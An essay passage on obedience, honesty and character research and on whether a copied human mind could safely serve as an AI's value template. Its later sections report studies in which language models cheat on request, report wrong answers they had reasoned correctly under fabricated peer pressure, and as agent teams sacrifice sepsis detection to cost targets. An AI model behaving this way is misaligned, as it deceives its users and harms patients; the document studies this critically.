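Narrower traits have a related problem, because each refinement makes the description of a person more accurate but less informative about anything she hasn't yet done. Funder describes a woman who is dominant at work but not at home, and who at home lets her husband decide about dinner but not about money. Similarly, knowing that someone is honest in bookkeeping lets us predict her bookkeeping well, but little else about how she will act.

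### Who resists an order?

In the baseline version of Milgram's experiment, 15 of the 40 participants refused under the same pressure that the other 25 gave in to, so something else must explain the difference. Yet psychologists often treated the experiment as the model of a "strong" situation, in which personality hardly matters. Each participant took part in only one version, so we can't tell from the results whether the people who refused in one would also have refused in another.

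Alan Elms and Milgram looked for a basis for obedience in personality in 1966, among participants from the first four versions of Milgram's obedience experiment. People who had been fully obedient scored higher on the F-scale, a questionnaire that measures authoritarian attitudes. This fits the Stanford prison study, in which prisoners with more respect for authority and convention lasted longer. Milgram nevertheless wrote in 1974 that he was certain obedience had a complex basis in personality, but that he and his colleagues had not found it.

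*Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues, 2015) reports a follow-up to the French game show experiment. About eight months after the experiment, the researchers telephoned the participants from the three versions in which the host had stayed on stage. They presented the call as an opinion poll and didn't mention the game show. The 66 people who agreed to take part rated how well 40 adjectives described them, which gave scores on the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality.

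Agreeable people, who tend to be cooperative and dislike upsetting others, had given stronger shocks ($r = 0.26$, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.47). So had conscientious people, who are self-disciplined and dutiful ($r = 0.34$, 95% interval 0.11 to 0.54). The other three traits, extraversion, neuroticism and openness to experience, were practically unrelated to shock strength. People who placed themselves further to the political left had given weaker shocks (a correlation of 0.32). So had women who were more willing to strike or occupy a factory. Men showed no such pattern, but with only 31 women and 35 men, that difference could easily be due to chance.

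The correlation for conscientiousness is about as large as the effect of making Milgram's participants hold the victim's hand to the plate, but it is very uncertain. About three quarters of the people in the three versions went to the last switch, so the correlations depend largely on how the about 16 people who stopped early differed from the rest. Bègue and colleagues had predicted the results for agreeableness and conscientiousness, but they tested seven personal characteristics. After correction for seven tests, conscientiousness only just remains significant and agreeableness does not.

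Another problem with the delay is that participants described their personalities after they knew what they had done. Someone who had pressed every switch might have come to think of himself as cooperative and dutiful, which is a kinder explanation than cruelty. Bègue and colleagues accept that taking part could have changed people, but consider a strong effect unlikely because these traits are fairly stable and eight months is a long time. Their argument is plausible for the traits themselves, but less so for people's descriptions of themselves, which were all the telephone survey could measure.

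Other attempts to link personality to disobedience have had mixed results. Bègue and colleagues list earlier studies that connected obedience with trustfulness, hostility, empathic concern and the desire for control, but warn that some of them did not meet minimal standards. They also mention an experiment by Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange in which participants could comply with an unethical request, refuse it or report it. None of the standard personality measures distinguished those who obeyed from those who didn't.

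If the French result is right, it fits the idea that Milgram's participants went on because they dreaded a confrontation. An agreeable person would find it especially hard to defy a host standing next to her, and a conscientious one would feel bound to finish what she had agreed to do. The result would also be a problem for anyone choosing a person as the template for an AI's values. Most people would look for someone who is kind in everyday dealings and has a strong sense of duty, and in this experiment people with those qualities gave the victim stronger shocks.

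### Cheating that nobody can see

Obedience experiments put people under direct pressure from someone in the room. Economists and psychologists have also studied what people do when nobody pressures them and they could lie without being caught. In the most common task, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives money according to the report. The experimenter never learns what anyone rolled, but can compare the group's reports with what a fair die would produce.

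Fischbacher and Heusi (2008), who introduced the task, estimated that 39% of the participants new to it were fully honest and that about 20% lied as much as they could. Many of the rest lied a little, claiming a better number than they had rolled but not the best one. Such estimates of honesty assume that nobody lies to earn less. Then only honest people report the number that pays worst, and one honest person in six will roll it. If 6.5% of the group report it, about six times as many, or 39%, must be honest.

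Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, and concluded that people "lie surprisingly little". On average, participants passed up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If people are paid the number they report from a die roll, honest reports average 3.5, and the average would be 6 if everyone reported a six. Taking a quarter of that possible gain would give an average of about 4.1. The average doesn't show how many people were completely honest, because a few big liars and many small ones can produce the same figure.

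*The Truth About Lies*, another large review, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, covered 565 experiments of four kinds, including die rolls and coin flips. Data Colada, a blog that checks published research, reports that the review estimated 52% of participants lied in die-roll tasks and 30% in coin-flip tasks. That would mean roughly half were honest about the die and 70% about the coin.

Neither figure is a fixed measure of human honesty. Data Colada points to two studies that the review coded as showing that everybody lied and two that it coded as showing that nobody did. An average of results this far apart depends heavily on which experiments researchers chose to run. The tasks also offer different temptations. Someone who rolls a two on a die can report a four and still feel fairly honest, but a coin toss leaves no room for a partial lie.

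Both the person and the circumstances affect how much people cheat. *The truth about lies*, a review by Gerlach and colleagues, lists the size of the reward and the effects on third parties among the situational factors, and sex and age among the personal ones. Abeler and colleagues, by contrast, found that honesty persisted even when the stakes were 500 times higher. The two reviews cover different mixtures of tasks, which may explain the disagreement. *The truth about lies* also found signs of substantial publication bias, so the published rates of cheating may be too high or too low.

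Honesty-humility is the trait researchers most often connect with cheating. It belongs to a six-trait alternative to the Big Five, and *The correlation of honesty-humility and learning goals with academic cheating* breaks it down into sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. People who score low on it cheat more. In *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness*, the average reported die roll was 4.13, close to the international average. Each unit of honesty-humility lowered the odds of reporting a higher number by 24% (95% interval 16% to 31%). If a unit is one standard deviation, this is equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.15.

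The trait probably predicts lying better than that figure suggests, because much of the difference between two people's reports is due to luck. An honest person can roll a six, and someone willing to lie may not need to. But even participants in the top tenth for honesty-humility reported fewer ones and twos, the lowest-paying rolls, than a fair die would give, so a high score doesn't guarantee honesty.

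*How often do you cheat?* (Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer, 2024) avoided the problem of luck by comparing what 63 people said they had achieved with what they actually achieved in a spot-the-difference puzzle, a throwing task and a test of strength. People who scored higher for social desirability, the tendency to present oneself in a good light, exaggerated their results more. The sample is small and the finding is tentative, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to screen templates with a questionnaire, because people with this tendency are also likely to exaggerate when asked how honest they are.

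## Does the evidence show that stable good character is rare?

Two American philosophers, Gilbert Harman and John Doris, argued around 2000 that the evidence shows stable good character is rare. They used famous experiments, including Milgram's, to attack virtue ethics, the tradition descending from Aristotle that puts good character at the centre of morality. Sreenivasan (2013), in *The situationist critique of virtue ethics*, separates this philosophical situationism from the psychological kind, because the psychologists made no philosophical claims. The philosophical view could be right even if the psychological one is wrong, since people may differ in lasting ways, as averages over many acts suggest, without many of them being reliably good.

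### The argument from trivial influences

*Character and Consistency*, a chapter of Doris's 2002 book, describes what a global trait would require. A temperate woman would drink moderately every time she went to the same restaurant, which Doris calls stability. She would also drink moderately at home, at airports and with hard-drinking friends, which he calls consistency. Many virtue ethicists add that good traits tend to come together, so that a generous person is more likely to be compassionate than callous. Doris accepts that people show stability, but doubts that they show consistency or that good traits come together. He also points out that consistency doesn't make someone good, since a Nazi who can't be bribed to spare Jews is consistent.

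The argument then runs as follows:

1. If most people had global traits such as compassion, they would act compassionately across the many different situations that call for it.
2. Experiments show that trivial features of a situation change whether most people do.
3. So most people do not have such traits.

*Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris 1998) opens with an experiment at a phone booth in a shopping plaza. Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return for some callers. As each caller came out, a woman dropped a folder of papers. Of the 16 people who had found a dime, 14 helped her pick them up, compared with one of the 25 who hadn't.

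Another often-cited study is the 1969 "Lady in Distress" experiment, in which participants heard a crash in the next room, a woman's scream and then cries of pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) reports that 70% of people who were alone tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing.

Nearly everyone who found a dime behaved well. The complaint is that people's behavior depended on the dime, whereas a compassionate person responds to someone else's need. The woman with the papers needed help just as much when the coin return was empty.

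Doris allows that a few people may be truly virtuous. Harman went further in 1999, writing that there might be "no such thing as character". By 2009 he no longer thought social psychology had shown that. The dispute is therefore about how many people have good character that stays stable across situations.

### From groups to individuals

Each person in these experiments faced only one situation. One group found a dime and a different group didn't, so it isn't obvious how the results could show that any individual is inconsistent.

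They can, with a little arithmetic. Suppose a share $p_1$ of people would help in one situation and a smaller share $p_2$ in another. At most $p_2$ of them can be people who would help in both, so

$$\text{share who would help only in the first} \geq p_1 - p_2$$

If the phone booth figures are right, at least 84% of callers would have helped if they had found a dime, but not otherwise. That would be enough to show that most people lack compassion that stays the same whether or not they find a dime.

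But a single comparison supports a claim about most people only if the gap is more than 50 percentage points. In the bystander studies that Latané and Nida reviewed, the average gap was about 22 points, which guarantees only that about 22% of people would behave differently. Several smaller gaps might come from different people and add up to a majority, but experiments that observe each person once can't show whether they do.

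### Local traits and a dangerous dinner

Doris proposes replacing global traits with local ones, which hold only within a narrow type of situation, such as being "dime-finding, dropped-paper compassionate". A person with this trait might always help pick up dropped papers after finding a dime, but never help in a situation that looks almost the same. On this view, people seem consistent in daily life mainly because their circumstances are so regular. The same person can also have both good and bad local traits. Doris mentions Wirths, a doctor and war criminal at Auschwitz who had earlier treated Jews in secret when the law forbade it.

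A review of Doris's *Lack of Character* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he never makes clear what counts as one situation. Doris treats behaviour towards close friends as a situation of its own, but friends can also be in a hurry or a bad mood. If any observed consistency can be attributed to people being in "the same situation", the theory is hard to test. Webber argues that the experiments support local traits only if a trait is understood as a link between stimulus and response that ignores the person's inclinations.

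Doris's view also faces an empirical problem. Fournier and colleagues found that people's general tendencies were much more stable than their responses to particular situations. We would expect the opposite if local traits were the basic units of personality. Patterns are harder to measure than averages, which may explain part of the difference, but the finding does not support Doris's view.

Doris's practical advice doesn't depend on local traits, and it is more persuasive. Suppose your spouse is away and a colleague you have been flirting with invites you to dinner. If you trust your character, you may go, certain that you would never be unfaithful. Doris thinks you should decline by phone, while it is still easy to act on what you value. People do seem to overrate themselves in this way. When Milgram asked people how far they would go in his experiment, their average answer was around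 150 volts, and nobody predicted going beyond 300. In the heart-trouble version, participants went up to 360 volts on average.

The advice also affects how people should follow the example of moral heroes. A perfectly faithful person could go to the dinner safely, but copying her might be a disaster for anyone weaker. Doris suggests asking instead what she would advise you to do, given your weaknesses. He admits that the method can't guarantee good conduct, because dangerous situations, such as a meeting, often look harmless to the people in them.

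### Was virtue ever supposed to be common?

Probably the most common reply from virtue ethicists is that virtue was always supposed to be rare. Aristotle wrote that most people avoid bad acts because they fear punishment, not because the acts are disgraceful. If he was right, virtue ethicists should expect to see experiments in which most people fail.

Defenders of virtue ethics who give this reply can account for every experiment on the list, but they have to accept that most people lack the virtues. They can still defend virtue ethics as a theory of how people ought to be. Doris answers that the theory then loses much of its appeal, because its supporters have usually claimed to describe how real people become good through upbringing and education. For someone who wants to know what an ordinary person is like, they have conceded the main point, and the reply doesn't explain what most people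 have instead of virtue.

### How the situation looks to the person in it

Other replies deny that the experiments test character properly. In *Errors about errors* (2002), Sreenivasan accepts the data for the sake of argument but argues that the experimental situations are inadequate tests of a trait in three ways. One is that the experimenters ignore how the participant understood the situation. Two situations may look alike to an experimenter but quite different to the person in them, so her behavior may be consistent as she sees it even when an observer thinks it isn't.

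Some psychologists describe personality in a similar way. Mischel's later work distinguishes the features of a situation that an outsider would list, such as being at a bowling alley or an office, from the ones that matter to the person. A man who feels criticised in both places may defend himself the same way. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this model leaves open whether people's traits are broad or narrow, and whether they are good.

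Sreenivasan's point is strongest where people misread what was happening. Some of the seminary students didn't realise that the man in the doorway might need help, and some of Milgram's participants were sure the shocks were fake, so neither group knowingly ignored someone in need. Doris replies that noticing is part of compassion, and that someone who stops noticing other people's distress whenever she is late is not reliably compassionate. He seems right about virtue, although she is less to blame than someone who notices and walks on.

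The reply doesn't cover the participants who believed they were hurting the learner and still continued. It explains the phone booth result only if finding a dime changed how the dropped papers looked to people, and it would be strange for a compassionate person's attention to depend on that.

Rachana Kamtekar argues in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004) that the experiments test for the wrong thing. They test for separate habits of stereotypical behaviour, whereas virtue ethicists think character involves the whole way someone reasons about what to do. An honest woman may tell the truth to a friend and lie to a murderer, and both acts can come from the same good judgement.

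A fair test of this reply is whether the person could give the influence as a reason for acting as they did. A hurried student could say that he had promised to be somewhere. A participant in Milgram's experiment could say that he had agreed to help with the research, or that he trusted the experimenter to know what was safe. But nobody could sensibly say, "I didn't help her because I hadn't found a dime." *Moral Psychology* (2006), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article that Doris co-wrote, concentrates on such influences because good reasoning can't explain their effects.

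Even when people could give a reason for what they did, it may be a bad one. Aristotle's practical wisdom is the ability to weigh reasons well, and someone who lets a promise to an experimenter outweigh a man's screams has weighed them badly. Kamtekar's reply therefore mostly explains the obedience in Milgram's experiment as a failure of judgement rather than of compassion. She counts both judgement and compassion as part of character, so her reply gives no reason to think that good character is common. Doris also remarks that unfailingly admirable ethical perceptions would be faint praise for a man who behaved only averagely.

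### Doubting oneself in company

The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver offered a narrower explanation in a 2005 reply to Harman and Doris. They argued that people in experiments like "Lady in Distress" are confused and afraid of embarrassment, and don't realise how strongly that fear holds them back. A woman who hears a scream while the stranger beside her sits still may doubt her own judgement, even if she cares a great deal about whoever screamed.

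This account fits Milgram's results well. Far fewer participants continued to the highest shock when the experimenter was out of the room or when two fellow teachers refused to go on. Those refusals would have reassured anyone who privately thought the shocks were wrong. The account also fits the policeman at Józefów who shot because he didn't want his comrades to think him a coward. But it doesn't explain the phone booth study, where the caller had nobody to disagree with, or the hurried students, who were alone when they passed the man in the doorway.

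If Sabini and Silver are right, the experiments reveal one weakness rather than a general lack of character, and people might learn to watch for it. But this one psychological cause could still contribute to much large-scale wrongdoing, which usually involves other people who seem sure that it is right. Sabini and Silver also accept that features of a situation with no moral significance of their own influence how people act.

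### Traits that are neither virtues nor vices

The philosopher Christian Miller (2023) thinks both sides have worked with too few categories. Aristotelians traditionally sort people into the virtuous, those who struggle but do right, those who know what is right but give in to temptation, and the vicious. According to a review of Miller's book *Character and Moral Psychology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that few people have virtues or vices and that most have what he calls mixed traits. These are as broad as virtues but include both good and bad dispositions.

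Choice's *Review of "Moral Character"* (2014), which discusses another of Miller's books, gives an example. People who have been made to feel guilty about breaking a camera are soon afterwards more inclined to help a stranger who has dropped some candy. Miller would say they have a lasting disposition to help when it relieves their guilt. This disposition is broad, because it produces kind acts in many different settings, but it isn't compassion, because they are acting partly for their own benefit.

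Mixed traits can explain every experiment discussed here, including the phone booth (if finding money cheers people up) and "Lady in Distress" (if fear of embarrassment blocks a wish to help). That is also a reason for caution, because someone who adds a new disposition to the mixture for each new result can explain any result. To show that a mixed trait is a real feature of a person, researchers would have to find the same disposition affecting that person's behavior in quite different situations. The camera experiment compared people who felt guilty with people who didn't, so it shows only that guilt increases helping on average, which Doris could accept.

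Miller's picture still seems the most believable, because it allows for both lasting differences between people and their sensitivity to circumstances. But it also makes a good person harder to pick out. *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* notes that people's judgements of each other's character could hardly be accurate if most traits were local, and that Miller's theory has also prompted an argument against trusting those judgements. A colleague who has seen someone help only when that person was in a good mood or felt guilty could easily mistake a mixed trait for kindness.

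### What is left after the failed replications?

Several of the experiments that Harman and Doris relied on, or that their supporters cite, are less well supported now than they were in 2002. The table gives the minimum share of people who would have to behave differently in the two situations if the original figures were right.

| Experiment | What changed | Result | Least share who would differ | How it stands |
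|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone booth | Finding a dime | 88% helped, against 4% | 84% | Replication problems |
| Lady in Distress | A passive stranger in the room | 70% helped when alone, against 7% | 63% | The effect is real, but usually much smaller |
| Good Samaritan | Being late | 63% helped when unhurried, against 10% | 53% | Only 18 people in the two groups |
| Milgram | Being told to raise the shocks | 62.5% went to 450 volts, against 2.5% | 60% | High obedience has recurred, but some participants doubted the shocks |
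| Stanford prison | Being made a guard | No uncoached group to compare | Unknown | Does not show what the role does by itself |

The phone booth result is suspiciously large. It is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.85, more than twice the level that Funder and Ozer consider a probable overestimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that many other studies have found that mood affects helping, so that idea may still be right. But a modest effect wouldn't show that most people's compassion depends on finding a coin. The Good Samaritan result is too imprecise to rely on, since the true figure could be anywhere from under 10% to nearly 80%, rather than the reported 53%.

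Doris and his co-authors answer that philosophers should look for a trend across many studies rather than rest their case on a few. This is sound advice, and the bystander effect has survived that kind of scrutiny. But a large number of studies doesn't guarantee that a trend is real. Dozens of studies supported moral licensing, and the effect still shrank towards zero in large replications.

That leaves much of the argument dependent on Milgram's experiment, which was already Harman's main support on this point, according to *Indispensability of Character* (2001), a paper by the philosopher Joel Kupperman. Milgram's groups were larger, and the 95% interval for the figure of 60% runs from roughly 41% to 73%. But his experiment doesn't support the claim that *trivial* features of situations change what people do. The features that made a large difference, such as the experimenter's orders and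 the presence of the victim, were central to the situation, while trivial ones, such as the prestige of the building, made no reliable difference. Doris could fairly reply that a polite request from a man with no power to punish anyone is a small thing compared with a victim's screams. The request is a weak excuse for continuing the shocks, but it is relevant to the decision in a way that finding a dime is not.

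Whether Milgram's results are enough on their own to show that stable good character is rare also depends on how reliable a trait has to be. Doris's standard for ordinary traits is that a person shows the relevant behaviour with a probability "markedly above chance". A woman who is kind to her friends, her patients and strangers on trains, and who fails only in Milgram's laboratory, easily meets it. Aristotle set a much higher standard, holding that a good person will never do hateful acts, even in the hardest circumstances. Participants who believed the shocks were real and went to 450 volts did not meet that standard. Milgram's results are therefore strong evidence against most people having virtue in Aristotle's sense, but weak evidence against most people being dependably decent in the situations they normally meet.

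It also doesn't show that the people who refused were virtuous. In the baseline version, 37.5% stopped before the end, but some of them might have given in to a different authority or to a group of friends. Adding more such tests can lower the share of people who would pass them all, but can't raise it. Even Buchmann, who refused at Józefów, gave in once when Trapp was away.

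## Which of these pressures would act on a copied human mind?

Buchmann refused to kill while he had a commander who backed him, and gave in when other people were in charge. A copied mind would depend on the people in charge far more than he did, because its operators would control the computer that runs it. Any claim that a copy would face pressures at least as strong as those people face is still an inference from experiments on people or from language models.

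A language model is the closest existing thing to a system trained on one person's judgements, because it learns from human text. But that text comes from a vast number of authors, and developers then train the model further to be helpful and to refuse some requests. A model's failure under pressure therefore shows that a system trained on human material can fail that way, but not that a copy of one particular person would.

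The table gives my best inferences for an emulated person. It includes isolation and power over others, two pressures that the classic studies barely tested.

| Pressure | Where it would come from | How operators could weaken it | How they could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Operators, or whoever controls them | Let the copy refuse at no cost | Erase each refusal and ask again |
| Peers | Staff, other AI systems, other copies | Collect each opinion before sharing any | Stage a unanimous group |
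| A role set by a leader | Whoever writes the briefing | Let the copy check the facts elsewhere | Control all it knows about the cause |
| Haste | Deadlines, rival projects | Run the copy faster | Shorten the deadlines |
| Distance from the victim | The work itself | Show the people affected | Replace people with totals |
| Being observed | Operators | Keep no records | Record everything |
| Power over others | The work itself | Limit what one copy can decide | Add resources and options |
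| Isolation | Operators | Provide company and outside contact | Cut off both |

### Orders

The emulated bookkeeper would still receive orders, since somebody has to tell her what the project wants. Milgram's participants could walk out, but she would run on a machine that somebody else can switch off. Each time she refused, operators could also restore her from a saved state and try a new wording. Unlike Milgram's participants, she would not remember the earlier orders or her objections to them. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of working, there would be about an 88% chance that she complied at least once in 20 attempts.

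Orders would matter less once the copy supplied the goals of an AI that nobody could overrule. Everitt and colleagues cite Bostrom's suggestion that an artificial general intelligence might think up to a million times faster than a person, which would make it very hard to control. Few of Milgram's participants went to 450 volts when no experimenter pressed them, so the copy might even behave better with nobody above it. But people would have to build and test the copy before it reached that position, and until then they could give it orders.

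A system trained on her judgements would presumably not dread saying no to a director's face. It might still obey readily, because developers usually reward models for following instructions. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, compared how human and machine agents responded to the same kind of request. They asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent that would report die rolls for them, at one cent per point. When the instructions called for full cheating, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98% of the time. Human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests, in this task and in a second one about evading tax, even though refusing cost them money. The models complied less often in the tax task than in the die task, at around 60%.

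The humans resisted more than Milgram's participants did, but they were reading written instructions with nobody standing over them. The stakes were also tiny, and all four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems. The finding about safeguards may hold up longer. Reminding the models that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity worked well only on GPT-4, the oldest of them. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes a template's general values will be enough, since nobody can write a ban for every task in advance.

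*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) also applied Milgram's procedure to a language model, and 75 of 100 simulated participants followed the experimenter's instructions to the end. That is close to the 26 of 40 in Milgram's first version, and the difference could easily be chance. Obedience dropped most at 300 volts, when the victim stopped cooperating, which is also where participants in Milgram's first version began to stop. The match may just reflect accounts of Milgram's experiment in the model's training data, so the researchers added a new scenario of destructive obedience with a different set-up. Even a good result on an unfamiliar scenario would show only that the model can predict how people respond to orders, not how it would respond to orders given to it.

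### Peers, including copies of oneself

Operators could give the bookkeeper any company they liked, including other copies of herself. She might care as much about their opinion as the policemen at Józefów cared about their comrades'. Operators could also invent colleagues for her, since she would have no independent way to check who was sending her messages.

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, gave three language models problems to solve after telling them that up to five other AI systems, all invented, had endorsed a wrong answer. With two such endorsements, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.43 on one set of problems, from 1.00 to 0.23 on another, and from 0.98 to 0.09 on a third. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell as low as 0.59, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave way. On the set where GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 0.23, its written reasoning was still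 valid in 68% of cases, so it had often worked out the right answer and then reported the wrong one.

Despite the paper's title, this is a test of conformity, not of whether bystanders help. It also isn't a moral test, and deferring to other experts is sometimes sensible. But two results matter for copies. Models gave in more readily when the supposed peers belonged to their own model family. One of the three models resisted completely, so giving in doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of learning from human text.

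*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides a better analogue of the bystander experiments. The paper compares one AI agent with a team of nine (a manager and eight programmers), all running on the same Claude model. The job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

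No program could do both. The test set had 28 septic patients out of 100, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, which puts the average at

$$\frac{27 \times 4000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1445$$

dollars or more. Every agent or team therefore had to choose between lives and money.

Teams of agents gave up more lives than single agents did. On Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points on Opus 4.7 and 35 on Opus 4.6, but only about 5 on Opus 4.1 and 1 on Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to fix a harm they had noticed. Across all the models, the gap was about 24 points, but it shrank to about 4 once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had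 tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

This looks a lot like the diffusion of responsibility in Darley and Latané's seizure experiment. Nothing in the task itself resembles that experiment, so the models were probably not imitating a scenario they recognised. There are still reasons for caution. Each programmer had been assigned one part of the job, so staying within it was partly obedience, and another Claude model labelled the transcripts. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gap was only 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other models. The same behaviours consistently explained part of that gap for only one of those models.

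I find this the most worrying language-model result for the template proposal. The agents in a team were as alike as copies can be, yet each would probably have done better alone. If people are similar in this respect, operators could not learn how a team of the bookkeeper's copies would behave by testing one copy alone.

Simulated peers have also affected how models treat others. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) had ten simulated people play a ball game in which some players excluded another. At one stage only one of the ten passed the ball to the players doing the excluding, but by the next stage eight did, giving reasons such as group harmony and wanting to be accepted. This experiment re-enacts published psychology, however, so here the models may well have learned the expected result in training.

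### Roles and the people who define them

An emulated person would get her role from whoever wrote her briefing, much as the Stanford guards got theirs from Zimbardo and Jaffe. Mark could draw on his own experience of police officers when he answered Jaffe. The bookkeeper would remember her old life, but operators could control everything she learned about her new one. If they told her that backdating an invoice would save a hospital, she might have no way to check. A trained system would be in the same position, since it normally gets its role from written instructions.

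Operators could also use roles to improve conduct. In the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues made one of the eight programmers responsible for the safety of the whole program and let that agent change any part of it. This raised the share of cases caught by about 26 points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification raised it by about 32 points. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the instructions told reviewers to look for safety problems. An independent ethics lead also improved the work of teams writing consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted to evade sanctions or make predatory loans. These results suggest that whether a role does harm or good depends on what the person assigning it asks for.

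### Haste

Running the bookkeeper faster would give her more time to think before an outside deadline, as Salamon says, but it would also make other people seem very slow. At a thousand times human speed, a one-minute wait for a colleague's answer would feel like almost 17 hours, and at a million times, nearly two years. She might be tempted to stop asking. Unlike the seminary students who were late for an appointment, she would have all the time she needed, but she would still have a reason not to wait for anyone's permission.

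A trained system presumably wouldn't feel late, but its operators could limit how much computation it uses for each decision. A tight limit might make it overlook someone in need, as some of the students did.

### Distance and delegation

I'd expect a copy to face the pressure of distance by default. Milgram's participants obeyed less when they had to touch the learner, and nearly all carried on when somebody else pressed the switch. A copy used as a value template would always be in the second situation, because the AI would carry out the copy's goals. Operators could show the copy some of the people affected, but could hardly show it all of them if there were millions.

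Köbis and colleagues also studied what people do when a machine acts for them. In two experiments with 597 and 801 participants, some people reported ten die rolls themselves, and about 95% of these people were honest. Others passed the job to a simple program. About 75% asked for honest reports when they had to write explicit rules, such as what to report after rolling a two, and about 50% did when they chose example data to train the program on. When they only set a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy.

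The last figure exaggerates the change, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, and people choosing at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. But the main results also held when the researchers looked at the reported numbers instead of that classification. The pattern also makes sense, since someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to say, or perhaps even think, that she wants the machine to lie.

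Whether machines make people behave worse depends a lot on the details of the arrangement. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked for cheating in about a quarter of cases, and there was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. In a different game, where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegating made people more cooperative. But the paper also cites an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a human.

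The vagueness of instructions matters for a template because someone whose mind supplies an AI's goals would be giving it something much closer to a setting on a dial than a list of rules. An otherwise honest person might choose a goal whose consequences she would never have approved one by one.

### Being watched, and having a record

Operators could watch a copy more closely than any employer has watched a person. Research on moral licensing suggests that people make a special effort to behave well in front of an audience until they have established that they are decent. Constant observation might therefore keep a copy's conduct good, but it would also make tests less informative, because operators need to know how the copy would behave once nobody could intervene. The die-roll studies suggest, though, that good conduct needn't disappear when observation stops.

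A trained system may have no reputation to protect, but a record of past deeds could still affect it. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) tests this by changing a language model's moral history while keeping the decision the same, and reports that the history can influence what the model chooses. This is close to an experiment on moral licensing if a good record makes a worse choice more likely, or on consistency if it makes another good choice more likely.

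Morally irrelevant details can also affect behavior. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) identifies several cases in which irrelevant material in a prompt led models to behave immorally. Doris made a similar claim about people, using the example of the dime in the phone booth. Operators might find such influences especially hard to remove, because they would first have to guess which irrelevant details affect behavior.

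### Power over others

A mind that supplied an AI's goals might have power over everyone, whereas the classic experiments gave people power over one victim or a few prisoners. The closest evidence comes from games with real money, and *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports two of them.

In the first, 162 business students acted as leaders and each decided once how to pay themselves and their followers. They could pick a default split, a fairer one, or one that paid the leader more but cost the followers more than the leader gained. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had an extra, even greedier option. The share who made a selfish choice was 39% with one follower and no extra option, about 60% with either three followers or the extra option, and 78% with both.

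The second experiment added a social norm. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students voted on what a responsible leader should choose, and only about 3% endorsed the selfish option. The 168 leaders then each made 15 decisions, and 72 of them gained followers and options during those rounds. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 47% of those with little power never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power. That difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, similar to the usual correlation between a personality questionnaire and behaviour.

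Leaders who scored higher for honesty started out less selfish, but honesty gave them no detectable protection against the effect of power. The study had 168 leaders, so it could have missed a moderate protective effect. Even so, the result weakens the case for solving the problem by choosing an honest person as the template.

I'm less sure that the games measure what power does to people. In the second game, a leader with one follower could gain 50 points by taking 60 from that person. A leader with three followers could gain the same 50 by taking 20 from each, which is easier to excuse. The extra option raised the possible gain from 50 to 150. Selfish choices rose only slightly when leaders had more followers ($p = 0.06$), and much more when they also had the extra option. Thinly spread harm and a bigger temptation could explain much of this without any change in the leader's character.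 But a template would face both of these pressures, so the result is relevant whichever explanation is right.

The finding about testosterone is shakier. Bendahan and colleagues found that power increased selfish choices most among leaders with high levels of the hormone. Dolan (2018), in *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests*, describes another study that linked high testosterone to a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. But *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*, a study of 1,002 young adults, found no link between the hormone and choices in several money games. It gave nobody extra power, so it doesn't directly test how power and testosterone act together. If the effect is real, it raises a problem for brain emulation, because engineers would have to decide what hormone levels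 to simulate.

An emulated person would have no use for cash, but she could still want things like more computing time, a guarantee that nobody will switch her off, or success for her project. A trained system might want nothing for itself, in which case we could learn little about it from these experiments. Operators could reduce the pressure by splitting decisions between several minds or limiting each mind's options. They couldn't remove it without giving up the proposal, which is meant to let one person's values guide something powerful.

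### Isolation

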